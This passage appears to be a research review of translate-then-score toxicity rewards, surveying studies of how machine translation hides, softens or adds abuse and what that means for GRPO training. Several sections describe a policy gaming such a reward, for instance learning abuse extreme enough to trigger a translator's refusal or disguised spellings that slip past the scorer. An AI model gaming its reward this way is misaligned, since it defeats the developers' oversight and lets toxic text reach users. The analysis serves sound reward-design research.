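A translator can have a low refusal rate overall but a high one among toxic comments. If a quarter of all comments are toxic and the translator refuses 5% of the total, all of them toxic, it refuses one toxic comment in five. In training, if the refusal message reached the English classifier, it would probably be scored as clean, and the toxic output would get nearly the full reward. Milder insults in the same GRPO group would be translated and get a lower reward, so the update would favour abuse extreme enough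 to trigger a refusal.

Fine-tuning Llama on translation data lowered the refusal rate in every language. Annotators checked a sample of the flagged refusals in five languages and found that the fine-tuned model had translated all of those comments. They also found that Minos over-counted refusals, since only 40% of the flagged Arabic outputs and 75% of the Malayalam ones were real refusals. For Ukrainian, the result is perfect in the paper's text but 70% in its table. The fine-tuned translator raised AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with a lot of text.

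### Portuguese: lost toxicity or corrected scores?

For *Should We Translate?* (2022), Kobellarz and Silva collected 128,898 Portuguese comments from two Brazilian news sites during the 2018 presidential election. They translated the comments with Microsoft's Azure service and scored both versions with Perspective API. About 96,000 comments remained after cleaning, which removed every comment shorter than ten words. Translation barely changed the scores of comments that had scored low in Portuguese, and it lowered the highest scores the most. Kobellarz and Silva concluded that translation artificially reduces toxicity and advised researchers to keep texts in their original language.

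Part of that pattern would appear even if translation lost nothing. The highest-scoring comments include many that the classifier happened to overrate, and these will tend to score lower when scored again, in any language. In two of the published examples, the score fell after translation, and three volunteers chose which score suited the comment better. In the first, a commenter calls somebody a drunk, gives a street address and challenges him to come and say it in person. The score fell from 0.861 in Portuguese to 0.547 in English, and all three volunteers chose the Portuguese score. In the second, the commenter says that excusing the mistakes of one's own side is the cancer of Brazil. The score fell from 0.805 to 0.357, and all three chose the English score.

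The three volunteers judged four samples of 100 comments each. They read the Portuguese original and picked the more fitting of the two scores without knowing which was which. For the comments with the largest gaps between scores, 53.3% of the votes went to the Portuguese score and 46.7% to the English one. For randomly chosen comments, the split was 57.7% to 42.3%. Agreement among the volunteers was low in every sample. Toxicity lost in translation should show most clearly in the large-gap sample, but with so few comments and judges, that vote is indistinguishable from an even split.

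Kobellarz and Silva considered whether Perspective simply scored Portuguese too high. They thought this unlikely because sets of plainly toxic texts received similar scores in the two languages, as did sets of plainly neutral ones. But the Portuguese and English sets came from different websites, and scores for plainly toxic or neutral texts are weak evidence of how the classifier treats the comments in between.

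Better evidence comes from a study with human labels, *Investigating the Effect of Machine-Translation on Automated Classification of Toxic Comments* (2022). Roy, Suresh and colleagues ran Perspective on Wikipedia discussion comments in five languages, before and after translation by Google. In Portuguese, Perspective's classification changed from toxic to non-toxic for 38.4% of all comments. In Russian, the more common change was from non-toxic to toxic, which affected 636 of 3,296 comments.

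Taken alone, the Portuguese figure looks like a very large loss of toxicity. The paper's accuracy, precision and recall figures are enough to calculate what share of the comments each version of the scorer flagged and what share people had labelled toxic.

| Language | Labelled toxic by people | Flagged in the original | Flagged after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37% | 20% | 30% |
| Italian | 27% | 18% | 27% |
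| Russian | 32% | 13% | 28% |
| Portuguese | 22% | 64% | 26% |
| Spanish | 45% | 27% | 36% |

The Portuguese scorer flagged about 64% of comments, but people had labelled only 22% as toxic, so roughly two in three flags were wrong. Even if translation had hidden every comment that people considered toxic, those comments could account for at most 22 of the 38 percentage points. At least 43% of the changes were therefore corrections, and all of them could have been. The same reasoning applies to the added toxicity in Russian. Perspective missed 62% of the toxic comments in the Russian originals, so about 750 of the 3,296 comments it passed were toxic according to the human labels. All 636 that were scored as toxic only after translation could be among them.

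In all five languages, translation brought the share of flagged comments closer to the share that people labelled toxic, so neither the Portuguese drop nor the Russian rise can be used to measure translation error. This doesn't show that the English scorer flagged the right comments, because Roy and colleagues compared its verdicts with the original-language verdicts, not with the human labels. Kobellarz and Silva observed their drop with the same scorer, also in Portuguese, and inflated Portuguese scores would also explain why their volunteers split almost evenly.

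### Inflated scores in German

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for German. The median Perspective score of German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines fell from 0.132 to 0.012 after translation into English. At a cut-off of 0.7, a moderator using the German scores would have removed about ten times as many tweets as one using the English scores.

The researchers blame the German scorer, and several of their checks support this explanation. The ten most common exact values made up more than a tenth of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, whereas scores for tweets from other countries were spread smoothly. Summaries of German Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, though an encyclopedia has little abuse in either language. When the researchers machine-translated the same Italian tweets into German and English, the German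 versions again scored higher.

As a further control, they translated Italian tweets into English with the same software and found almost no change in score. Translation alone therefore does not lower the score of an ordinary tweet. But the median Italian tweet scored only 0.026 before translation and had little room to fall, so this control cannot show how translation affects the scores of strongly abusive tweets.

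Nogara and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9 between a tweet's German score and the size of its drop, which they take as a sign that the bias is worst for the most toxic tweets. But the drop is the German score minus the English score, so it would correlate with the German score in any case. If the German and English scores were unrelated and the English ones varied half as much, the correlation would still be 0.89. The tweets had no human labels that could show whether the bias is in fact worst for the most toxic ones.

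The unversioned updates that Hartmann and colleagues describe may have removed the German fault since 2023.

### Urdu, Finnish and a newer native classifier

More recent work uses language models instead of Perspective. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label about 4,500 Urdu comments as hateful, offensive or normal, first in the original and then in the model's own English translation. Some comments used Latin script or mixed Urdu with English. The share of comments whose label changed ranged from 15.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31.6% with Qwen-2.5. The models labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of comments normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English. The researchers call these "missed in Urdu", which assumes that the English label is right, so a harmless comment that sounded offensive in translation would also count as missed.

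Kara-Isitt and colleagues' comparison of two translators matters more for a reward. On a subset of 125 comments, GPT-4o changed its label for 15 after Google translated them into English and for 31 after a small version of NLLB did. Across the three models retested, labels on the two translations matched for only 77% to 86% of comments. The researchers attribute the gap to NLLB's weaker Urdu. Switching translators during training would change the reward for a substantial share of outputs, even if the classifier stayed the same.

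Native classifiers have improved as well. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) introduces OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages with an average per-language AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for its predecessor, MuTox. A version trained only on English and Spanish comments still reached 0.82 across 30 test languages. Bell and colleagues tested neither classifier, and their figures cannot be compared directly with these averages because the test sets differ. Still, the unmatched native classifiers that translation beat in 2025, several of which scored below 0.70, are no longer the right baseline.

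Developers can also translate the training data rather than the texts they want to score. In *Toxicity Detection in Finnish Using Machine Translation*, Eskelinen, Silvala and colleagues (2023) translated Jigsaw's English comments into Finnish, for less than 100 dollars, and trained a Finnish classifier on them. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic comments found. On translated test comments, the Finnish classifier scored 0.66, close to the 0.69 of an English classifier on the originals, while a multilingual model trained only on English data scored 0.57. On 2,260 comments originally written in Finnish, the Finnish classifier's lead over the multilingual model was wider, at 0.58 to 0.45.

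The researchers also translated the Finnish training set back into English and trained another English classifier on the result. It scored 0.67 on the original English test comments, a loss of 0.02. Individual comments could change much more. A crude English insult that annotators had labelled severely toxic became a Finnish phrase that can express affection. A classifier that learns from 160,000 translated comments can average over such errors, but a translate-then-score reward depends on one translation of each output, so every error affects an update directly. The small loss that Eskelinen and colleagues measured is therefore much stronger evidence for training classifiers on translated data than for translating outputs at scoring time.

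### Why a good ranking can be a poor reward

AUC compares toxic and harmless comments from the whole test set, whereas GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt. The second comparison is harder and can lead to the opposite conclusion.

Suppose a policy writes ten outputs for a prompt about gardening, one of them toxic, and ten for a prompt about a football brawl, nine of them toxic. The scorer responds only to the topic, giving every gardening output 0.1 and every brawl output 0.8. Of the 100 possible pairs of a toxic and a harmless output, the toxic one scores higher in 81, ties in 18 and scores lower in one. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.90, higher than most of the translated results in the table. But the policy learns nothing from these scores, because all outputs for the same prompt get the same reward and every advantage is therefore zero.

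If the scorer rates toxic outputs 0.01 lower than harmless ones on the same topic, the AUC is still 0.81, about the same as the translated result for German, but GRPO pushes the policy towards toxicity on both prompts. Conversely, a scorer that overrates everything written about one topic will have a poor AUC, but the error cancels within each prompt and does not harm GRPO.

AUC is also insensitive to rare but systematic errors. If translation makes one toxic comment in 50 score the same as a harmless one, and the scorer is otherwise perfect, the AUC is still 0.99. Training would remove the other 49 and leave that one at least as probable as before.

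The size of the scores also matters, and AUC doesn't measure it. If translation halved every score, the ranking would stay the same, but the gap in reward between toxic and clean text would halve. Under the exponential formula with β = 0.1, cutting that gap from 0.8 to 0.4 leaves about 55 times as much toxic text relative to clean text. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, which would undo a uniform halving, but these studies give no evidence that the change is uniform.

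The studies that compare scores before and after translation measure score levels but not reward accuracy. Under GRPO, a drop in the toxicity score after translation makes the reward less accurate if it is larger for a toxic output than for a clean output to the same prompt, and larger than needed to correct any error in the original-language score. To detect this, researchers would need several outputs for each prompt, ranked by readers of the original language, and none of these studies has such data.

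### From human comments to model outputs

People wrote the comments in these tests without any reward from the scorer, so an error affects only the comments that happen to contain the phrase that triggers it. A policy in training will produce more of the errors that raise its reward, as in the three-type example, so an error rate measured on human comments describes at best the start of training.

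Commenters who try to evade moderation are usually trying to get past a native scorer or a human moderator. One Brazilian commenter broke up words with full stops and digits, writing the Portuguese for "damned" as "M.4LD.Y.T.A.". Perspective still scored the original at 0.676. The translator left the disguised words unchanged, and the English version scored 0.243. The disguised spelling failed to evade the Portuguese scorer but would have earned a good reward under translate-then-score, and a policy that sampled it could learn to use it.

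The difference could also favour a translated reward, at least early in training. Models make fewer spelling mistakes than people commenting on news articles, and standard spelling is easier to translate, so some of the errors in these tests may be rare in model outputs. Testing the scorer on samples from the starting model would show whether they are rare at first, but after a thousand updates the model no longer writes the same kind of text.

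## What translation removes and adds: slurs, euphemism and register

Translation can hide abuse because the translator makes a mistake, or because the offence has no English equivalent and even a correct translation reads as harmless. A Burmese post from 2018 illustrates both problems. According to Arab News' *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after anti-Rohingya posts*, it urged readers to kill every "kalar" they saw in Myanmar. "Kalar" is a slur for the Rohingya Muslim minority. Facebook's automatic translation read "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar", and the company switched the feature off after Reuters reported the mistranslation.

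A better translator would not have made that mistake. Reuters printed an accurate English version, but it left "kalars" in Burmese, and the reporter had to add a sentence telling readers that the word is pejorative. A toxicity classifier has to score the translation without that explanation.

### Slurs without an English equivalent

An accurate translation of that post would probably get a high score however the translator handled the slur, because the post calls for killing. In a quieter sentence, such as "a kalar family has moved in next door", only the slur expresses contempt. If the translator copies the word, it was probably absent from the English comments used to train the classifier, which might treat it as a surname. If the translator writes "a Rohingya family", the English is neutral and a low score is correct. An English slur for some other group would keep the contempt but change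 its target, and the score would depend on which slur the translator picked.

Malfunctions also leave words untranslated. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) used the commercial service DeepL to translate 300 English political tweets into Polish and Russian. About 7% of the translations contained errors, most often because DeepL had translated only the first part and left the rest in English. It returned some tweets that opened with a username placeholder entirely untranslated. If the same fault occurred when translating from Polish into English, an English classifier would be scoring Polish text, and its score would mean very little.

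### Euphemisms and idioms taken literally

A euphemism is an indirect expression that softens a harsh or taboo subject, such as death, illness or sex. *FEED PETs* (2023) describes euphemisms as specific to a culture and quick to change, so dictionaries don't keep up with them. Many, such as "let go" in English, also have a literal meaning, so the right reading depends on the sentence. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of Turkish and English, has GPT-4o read a sentence and decide whether a given term is euphemistic or literal.

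If a translator renders a euphemism for killing literally, the English reads as harmless and the threat is lost. If it recognises the euphemism, it can use an equally indirect English phrase, but the classifier must then recognise that phrase too. It can also state the threat outright, which makes the text easier to classify but blunter than the original.

Idioms fail in a similar way. *ACES* (2022), a collection of test sentences for automatic translation metrics, includes the German "ich verstand nur Bahnhof", which literally means "I only understood train station" and corresponds to the English "it was all Greek to me". German also has an insulting idiom, "du hast nicht alle Tassen im Schrank", which tells someone that they are not right in the head. A literal translation is "you don't have all the cups in your cupboard", which contains nothing for a toxicity classifier to flag. These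 losses are translator errors, because English has close equivalents for both idioms.

### Contempt carried by grammar

Speakers of some languages can express contempt through word forms that English lacks. Hindi has three words for "you": *āp* is respectful, *tum* is familiar, and *tū* is for intimates, small children and people the speaker looks down on. "Āp kaun haiṁ?" and "tū kaun hai?" both translate correctly as "who are you?", but the second can be a deliberate insult when said to a stranger. In Japanese, adding *-yagaru* to the verb "do" turns a neutral question about what someone is doing into a hostile one, but the plain English translation stays the same.

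A translator can convey an insulting *tū* by writing "who the hell are you?", but it must then estimate how strong the insult was. *Tū* is affectionate between old friends, so the same wording would add toxicity to a friendly greeting. The translator may need the prompt to tell whether *tū* is insulting or affectionate.

Translation can also erase differences in intensity between words, even when English could preserve them. In a Hindi example from *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), the speaker ranks two kinds of slap, *lāpaṛ* and the harder *jhāpaṛ*. The English translation used "slap" for both and turned the ranking into physical position, with one slap on top of the other. The benchmark requires two different words here, and English has them, for instance "slap" and "smack".

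### Dialect, mixed languages and disguised spelling

Machine translation tends to turn informal speech into standard English. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) translated meme captions from six language communities with Google Translate. Bengali sarcasm often lost the small markers that signalled it and became a benign statement. Arabic dialect expressions and local political references became generic phrases with nothing for a hate detector to catch. Wang and colleagues describe these losses but don't count them.

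Two native speakers rated 50 translated captions for each language pair, on a scale where 4 was the best score. For meaning, translations into English averaged 4.00 from German, 3.75 from Arabic, 3.11 from Italian, 3.00 from Bengali and 2.89 from Spanish. The paper presents the ratings as evidence that meaning suffers more than linguistic correctness. But the averages for meaning and correctness are identical in eight of the nine pairs, so the raters may not have distinguished between the two.

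The evidence on mixed languages is inconsistent. Urdu speakers online often write in Latin letters and use English words such as "meeting" and "attend" in an Urdu sentence. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found that translating these texts changed their labels less than translating texts in Urdu script, for all five models they tested. They suggest this is because Latin-script Urdu shares more words and word fragments with English. However, they had only one dataset of each kind, and they converted the mixed one's emotion labels into abuse labels. They also cite *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (2024), a study of hate speech against LGBTQIA+ people, as finding that detection drops visibly when the translated text mixes languages. Both findings could be true, because a label that stays the same after translation may have been wrong both times.

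Disguised spelling is harder still. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, studied a Chinese internet code that began around 2015, partly to get around censorship. Its users replace characters with similar-sounding ones or emoji, or break them into their component parts. For example, 滚粗克 (*gǔn cū kè*) imitates a dialect pronunciation of 滚出去 (*gǔn chū qù*), "get out". Another expression, a threat to scatter somebody's ashes, replaces the character for "bone" with a picture.

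Lin and colleagues had 14 language models rewrite 1,099 such expressions in standard Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with 44.9% fully right, compared with 39.7% for GPT-5.2 and 12.6% for the small Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek-V3.2 also graded the answers, including its own, but its grades agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 150. Every model in that comparison received lower translation scores on toxic expressions than on safe ones. Newer models may do better, but a reward that needs hundreds of translations per update is likely to use a small model.

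The same models were better at judging whether the coded text was toxic. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 73.1% of the time and Qwen3-8B 64.4%, on a balanced set where guessing would give about 50%. A model can apparently recognise hostility in a sentence that it cannot write out. A native scorer could use that ability, whereas a translate-then-score reward gives the scorer only the written-out sentence. The comparison is indirect because Lin and colleagues did not score the translations for toxicity, and a reward would need them in English.

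### A round trip through eight languages

The most direct measurement of toxicity lost in translation comes from Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), whose *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* introduces DetoxLLM, a system that rewrites abusive English politely. To test whether translation could turn their English training data into data for other languages, they used NLLB to translate 1,000 pairs, each a toxic English text and a non-toxic version of it, into another language and back. An English classifier then labelled the results, and a separate model measured how similar each was to the original text.

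| Language | Toxic texts still classed as toxic | Non-toxic texts still classed as non-toxic | Similarity, toxic texts | Similarity, non-toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 59.8% | 97.0% | 77.0 | 84.0 |
| Spanish | 49.1% | 98.0% | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| Russian | 47.7% | 97.6% | 67.8 | 77.4 |
| Arabic | 38.3% | 97.2% | 61.5 | 73.5 |
| Chinese | 27.1% | 98.1% | 55.7 | 68.1 |
| Ukrainian | 26.7% | 98.2% | 59.1 | 69.4 |
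| German | 26.2% | 98.3% | 50.0 | 55.6 |
| Amharic | 21.7% | 97.9% | 62.1 | 71.1 |

Khondaker and colleagues concluded that toxicity does not carry over in translation, and that each language needs its own newly generated data. The losses are large, but the table doesn't show what share of the toxic originals the classifier recognised before translation. The researchers had selected the texts with other classifiers, so this one may have missed some of them. If it recognised only 80%, the loss through Hindi would be about 20 percentage points instead of 40. The comparison between languages doesn't depend on this share, because every language started from the same texts. The classifier flagged only 36% as many toxic texts after translation through Amharic as after translation through Hindi.

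Much of the loss of toxicity seems to come from poor translation in general. Across the eight languages, the share of toxic texts that stayed toxic correlates at 0.86 with how similar the toxic texts remained to their originals. But toxic texts also lost more content than non-toxic ones in every language, by 6 to 12 points of similarity. Slang and misspellings could explain that gap just as well as any softening of insults.

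The German row looks wrong. NLLB was trained on far more German text than Amharic, yet even the polite German texts were less similar to their originals after translation than the polite Amharic ones. A technical fault, such as truncated output, would explain this better than any property of German.

A round trip also includes translation out of English, which the reward pipeline does not, and some of the toxicity may have been lost in that step. If the classifier had recognised every original text as toxic and both steps had lost the same proportion, translation into English alone would keep 77% of the toxic texts for Hindi and 47% for Amharic. The true figure for Amharic may be higher, since *Omnilingual MT* reports that models understand low-resource languages much better than they write them.

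The test could also underestimate the loss. It starts with English insults, which each have at least one English form that the return translation could recover, so it excludes slurs such as "kalar".

### Asking the translator to keep the insult

Chat models used as translators may soften abuse because their safety training discourages offensive language. They may instead refuse to translate it, as in the tests for *Translate, then Detect*. A developer can instruct them to preserve the offensive language. Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, translating Singlish, Singapore's mixture of English, Malay, Hokkien and other languages, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

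They first built a set of example translations for 20 Singlish sentences, half harmful and half benign. Three language models proposed translations, and annotators chose among these or wrote their own over three rounds of voting. The final set included nine machine translations each for Chinese and Tamil but only two for Malay, because annotators often preferred colloquial Malay spellings. They then compared four models, and GPT-4o mini performed best. For each new sentence, its prompt included the 15 most similar examples for Chinese, the 10 most similar for Malay and all 20 for Tamil.

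People then rated 200 of the resulting translations, along with the 20 examples that served as references, from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone. The similarity scores in the table are for GPT-4o mini on the 20 sentences. The direct score compares the original Singlish with its translation, and the back-translation score compares the original with a version translated back into Singlish.

| Target language | Direct similarity | Back-translation similarity | Rating, machine translations | Rating, references |
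|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 69.5 | 77.1 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
| Malay | 72.8 | 80.1 | 4.09 | 4.08 |
| Tamil | 29.5 | 80.5 | 2.49 | 3.30 |

The Chinese and Malay translations came close to the references, but the Tamil ones did not. Annotators described the Tamil translations as sanitised or emotionally flat, with softened insults and polite forms in place of rude ones. Even the Tamil references averaged only 3.30, which suggests that some of the tone had no natural Tamil form. But only two people rated the Tamil, and both tended to give low marks. The human evaluation included no translations made without the examples, so it does not measure how much the examples helped.

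The result for Tamil was reversed on back-translation similarity, where it scored highest of the three. GPT-4o mini may have softened insults when translating into Tamil and then restored their force when translating back into Singlish. A developer who relied on back-translation to check a translator would have missed the problem. Direct similarity was no better a guide. Even the Tamil references scored only 30.8 on it, so the low score mostly reflects how the similarity model handles Tamil.

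Instructions without examples may not be enough to preserve tone in translation. Kara-Isitt and colleagues told their models to preserve tone and intensity exactly and not to soften or sanitise anything, but many labels still changed. The study had no run without the instruction, so it can't show how much the instruction helped.

A prompt that asks a translator to preserve vulgarity can also lead it to add some. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) translated English tweets into Polish with a prompt that told the model to keep slang, vulgarity and aggression and to find natural Polish swear words. The prompt's only worked example is a tweet about #MeToo that contains no swearing and ends with "smh" ("shaking my head"), but its Polish version ends with "no kurwa", a strong obscenity. A translator that learned from a similar example to add swearing to its English would lower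 the reward for clean outputs.

### Toxicity that translation adds

Research on toxicity in machine translation has studied this opposite error closely. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, used NLLB to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", come from templates that combine a noun with a description of a person. A program counted a translation as toxic if it contained an entry from a list of toxic words in that language.

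The rate of added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% and was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The maximum is 5% partly because the researchers excluded languages with higher rates, judging their word lists faulty. Native speakers checked the flagged sentences for a sample of languages. They confirmed all 1,827 in Spanish and all but one of 898 in French, but rejected 36% in Persian and 59% of the 49 in simplified Chinese, where the listed words had innocent meanings.

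Some of the added insults were mistranslations, as when "gangly" became *malparit*, a Catalan word for "bastard". Others were hallucinations, words with no counterpart in the source, as when the French translation of "I love being chubby" included *chatte*, vulgar slang for the female genitals. Costa-jussà and colleagues used an interpretability method to estimate how much each translated word depended on the source sentence. By that measure, 45.6% of the toxic words depended strongly on the source and were probably mistranslations, while hallucination was more likely for the rest.

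A mistranslated word can cause the same error in the reward wherever it occurs, while an invented insult may appear in one sentence and not in the next. "Queer" appeared in about 780 test sentences and was translated as something toxic in 374 of them in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French and 24 in Catalan.

These figures are for translation out of English, but the reward relies on translation into English. *Omnilingual MT* covers both directions for 207 languages. It uses OmniTOX to score each source sentence and its translation, adjusts for the classifier's average score in each language, and flags a translation if its toxicity rose by more than a set threshold and its probability of being toxic is above 0.20. The flagged share for translation into English was 1.10% for NLLB, 0.25% for Gemma 3, and 0.69% and 0.52% for the project's own two systems. It was no more than 0.07% for any of these systems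 when translating out of English.

Even these small shares may be mostly false alarms. The team set the thresholds so that about 5% of the test set's own professionally written sentence pairs would exceed them. The second condition then removed most of the remaining flags.

The paper's test sentences were all non-toxic, so its results show only that clean text mostly stays clean. They don't support its inference that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the source text. A translator that always produced clean text would add no toxicity but remove all of it. Costa-jussà and colleagues explicitly exclude deleted toxicity from their definition. Khondaker and colleagues measured both added and deleted toxicity with the same translator, and found that at most 3% of the non-toxic texts came back as toxic, but at least 40% of the toxic ones came back as non-toxic.

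A translator that tends to use common, neutral wording will rarely add insults, but for the same reason it will often soften those in the source text. Choosing a translator for its low rate of added toxicity could therefore cause more of the original toxicity to be lost.

### Harmless speech that sounds abusive in English

A low rate of added toxicity can still affect many updates. If 1.1% of clean outputs sound toxic after translation, about one in twelve GRPO groups of eight outputs will contain at least one such error. If the other seven have equal rewards, the misjudged output gets an advantage of −2.65, however small the difference in score. Errors tied to particular words or topics matter most because they recur.

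In the study by Costa-jussà and colleagues, 1.5% of translations that mentioned sexual orientation contained added toxicity, compared with 0.4% of those about disability. "Queer" is a reclaimed slur, a former insult that many of the people it targeted now use for themselves. A translator has to work out from the context whether the word is used as an insult or in its reclaimed sense. In Colombia, friends call each other *marica*, roughly "mate", although the dictionary meaning is a homophobic insult. If the translator chooses the dictionary meaning, the classifier receives a slur instead of a friendly greeting.

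Friendly insults and exaggerations have the same problem. The Finnish phrase that Eskelinen and colleagues found can express affection, but translating it back into English could produce the crude insult it came from. Wang and colleagues describe an Arabic meme about a lovers' quarrel, whose caption Google translated as "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers would take the caption as harmless exaggeration, because the verb is weaker in this use than "hate" is in English. The translation is correct word for word, but the model given this translation classified the meme as hate speech.

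Sometimes every available translation sounds worse than the original. One of Lin and colleagues' coded sentences, which annotators had labelled non-toxic, literally asks a young man whether he doesn't want his life. That sounds like a threat in English, and the researchers' own translation, "Young man, are you out of your mind?", sounds like an insult. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, a Chinese sentence about a kitten being playfully cute is translated as the kitten "acting coquettishly", a mistranslation that would be alarming in a sentence about a child.

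A better translator could avoid the flirtation in the kitten example, but the classifier would cause part of this problem even without translation. Khondaker and colleagues' English data include a Wikipedia editor's remark that a colleague deserves a good "trout slapping", the site's running joke for a mild telling-off. The dataset labels the remark toxic, and ChatGPT's explanation of the label describes the trout as a threat of physical harm.

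## Training experiments with toxicity rewards and with rewards that cross languages

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on a complete translate-then-score toxicity reward, and two reviews from 2026 describe none. Dan and colleagues list translation as a way to detect toxicity and to rewrite toxic text, but not as a source of training rewards. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues narrowed about 1,500 records to 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. The only translate-then-classify pipeline they describe is the one that Bell and colleagues tested on human-written comments. Both reviews could have missed a study, and a company could have run such training without publishing it.

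The most closely related experiments each include only part of the pipeline. Some translate the policy's outputs to compute a reward, but the reward measures reasoning or general quality. Others train against toxicity without translating anything. The results are stronger evidence if the final measurement was independent of the training signal, because a model trained on a score will usually improve on that score, even where the score is wrong.

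### Rewards computed on translated outputs

The closest match is a reasoning experiment by Faisal, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multilingual Reasoning with Verifiable Semantics from a High-Resource Expert Model*. They used GRPO to train two models in eight languages, including Hindi, Korean and Polish. For each question, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote a reference response in English. The policy responded in the target language, and its reward depended on how closely its response matched the meaning of the reference.

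The researchers measured how close the policy's text was to the reference in three ways. The first used COMET, a metric trained on human ratings of translations, to score the policy's text as a translation of the reference. The second compared the two texts directly with an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The third translated the policy's text into English with Tower+, a translation model with 9 billion parameters, and then compared the two English texts. The third reward has the same structure as a translate-then-score reward, with a similarity measure in place of the toxicity classifier.

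Each response had a reasoning part and a final answer, which could be rewarded in different ways. The table shows the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four reasoning benchmarks after training. Before training, its average was 51.2.

| Reward for the answer | Reward for the reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | COMET | 53.1 |
| COMET | Direct similarity | 57.7 |
| COMET | Similarity after translation | 58.0 |
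| Direct similarity | Direct similarity | 57.4 |
| Similarity after translation | Similarity after translation | 57.3 |
| COMET | Both similarities added together | 59.6 |

Translation made almost no difference in either direction, so a policy can learn from a reward computed on translations of its outputs, at least with a capable translator and in languages with plenty of text.

Adding the two similarities worked best. Faisal and colleagues say this is because the direct comparison and the translation make different errors, so each compensates for the other's. But the sum also roughly doubles the weight of the reasoning relative to the answer. Their version of GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so a larger reward also means larger updates. The comparison does not include a run that counts the direct similarity twice, which would have separated these explanations.

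The final measurement was largely independent of the reward, because the benchmarks have fixed correct answers and neither Tower+ nor the embedding model was used to score them. The gains also extended to six languages outside the training data, including Bengali and Swahili.

These results carry over to toxicity only in part, because translation errors affect the two rewards differently. If Tower+ mistranslates a correct Hindi solution, its similarity to the reference falls and the update penalizes a good output. A mistranslation is unlikely to bring a wrong solution closer to the reference by accident, although a translator might correct a small mistake. Under a toxicity reward, any translation error that drops an insult helps a bad output. The reasoning experiment therefore mostly tested errors that penalize good outputs, which are milder than errors that reward bad ones.

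Faisal and colleagues also trained the same model with PPO and a multilingual reward model from Nvidia, which needs no translation. The trained model reached only 52.0. This is weak evidence against native scorers, because Nvidia's model scored responses without the reference, which contained a strong model's solution. A toxicity reward could not use a reference in the same way, since a harmless reply can say almost anything.

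An earlier project, *Okapi* (Lai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), used translation to rank outputs instead of scoring them. It trained models to follow instructions in 26 languages. A model wrote four responses to each of 42,000 instructions per language, and ChatGPT translated the responses into English and ranked them for correctness, coherence and naturalness. The project used these rankings to train a separate reward model for each language, which it then used in PPO with β = 0.05.

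These reward models read the original language, so all responses were translated before reinforcement learning began. Each language required 168,000 translated responses, about a third of the 500,000 that the run described earlier would need. The policy could not exploit the translator directly during training, but it could still exploit any errors the reward model had learned from the translations. For instance, if ChatGPT had regularly dropped a slur when translating, it would have ranked responses containing that slur as clean. ChatGPT had one advantage over an English classifier, because the original responses stayed in the conversation while it ranked the translations.

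The table compares two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model BLOOM on multiple-choice tests of science (ARC) and common sense (HellaSwag). One version was trained only on example responses, and the other was also trained with reinforcement learning. Both used the same 158,000 instructions in total.

| Languages | ARC, examples only | ARC, with reinforcement learning | HellaSwag, examples only | HellaSwag, with reinforcement learning |
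|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 high-resource | 32.3% | 34.0% | 44.5% | 46.6% |
| 11 medium-resource | 28.0% | 29.8% | 36.9% | 38.9% |
| 7 low-resource | 24.7% | 25.6% | 31.2% | 32.3% |

The gain was about half as large in low-resource languages. This could be due to worse translations or to BLOOM's weakness in these languages, where its ARC scores are no better than guessing among four options. Lai and colleagues did not have ChatGPT rank the untranslated responses for comparison, so the effect of translation remains unknown.

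Their final measurement was only partly independent. The tests have fixed answers, but ChatGPT translated both the test questions and the training data, so a consistent error could appear in both. A multiple-choice test also can't detect rude or clumsy writing, and a better score doesn't show whether ChatGPT could judge the naturalness of a Bengali response from its own English translation.

### A judge that sees an English reference

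In *Gained In Translation*, Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues (2026) gave the judge, GPT-4o mini, an English solution to refer to when comparing outputs, instead of translating the outputs. They first trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and solutions translated into 18 languages, then applied a variant of GRPO. Each output received one point for a correct answer, one for the right format and one if more than 70% of it was in the target language. A fourth term, between 0 and 1, was the share of comparisons it won against the other seven outputs for the same prompt.

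The researchers tested the judge separately by pairing solutions of known quality. The table shows how often it picked the better one.

| Pair of solutions | Without the English reference | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer both right, against both wrong | 76.4% | 85.8% |
| Both answers wrong, only one with sound reasoning | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| Both answers right, only one with sound reasoning | 81.1% | 77.2% |

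The reference helped the judge most when both answers were wrong. Without it, the judge did no better than guessing in those cases. When both answers were right, the reference made the judge slightly worse, perhaps because a matching answer made the judge more likely to miss flawed reasoning.

The better judge produced only a slightly better model, with an average accuracy of 64.6% after training with the reference and 63.5% without it. One mathematics test improved by 3.2 points, while a general knowledge test fell by 1.0. Both runs gave a separate point for a correct answer, so much of the training signal did not depend on the judge. A translated toxicity reward has no such answer check, so its scorer would matter more.

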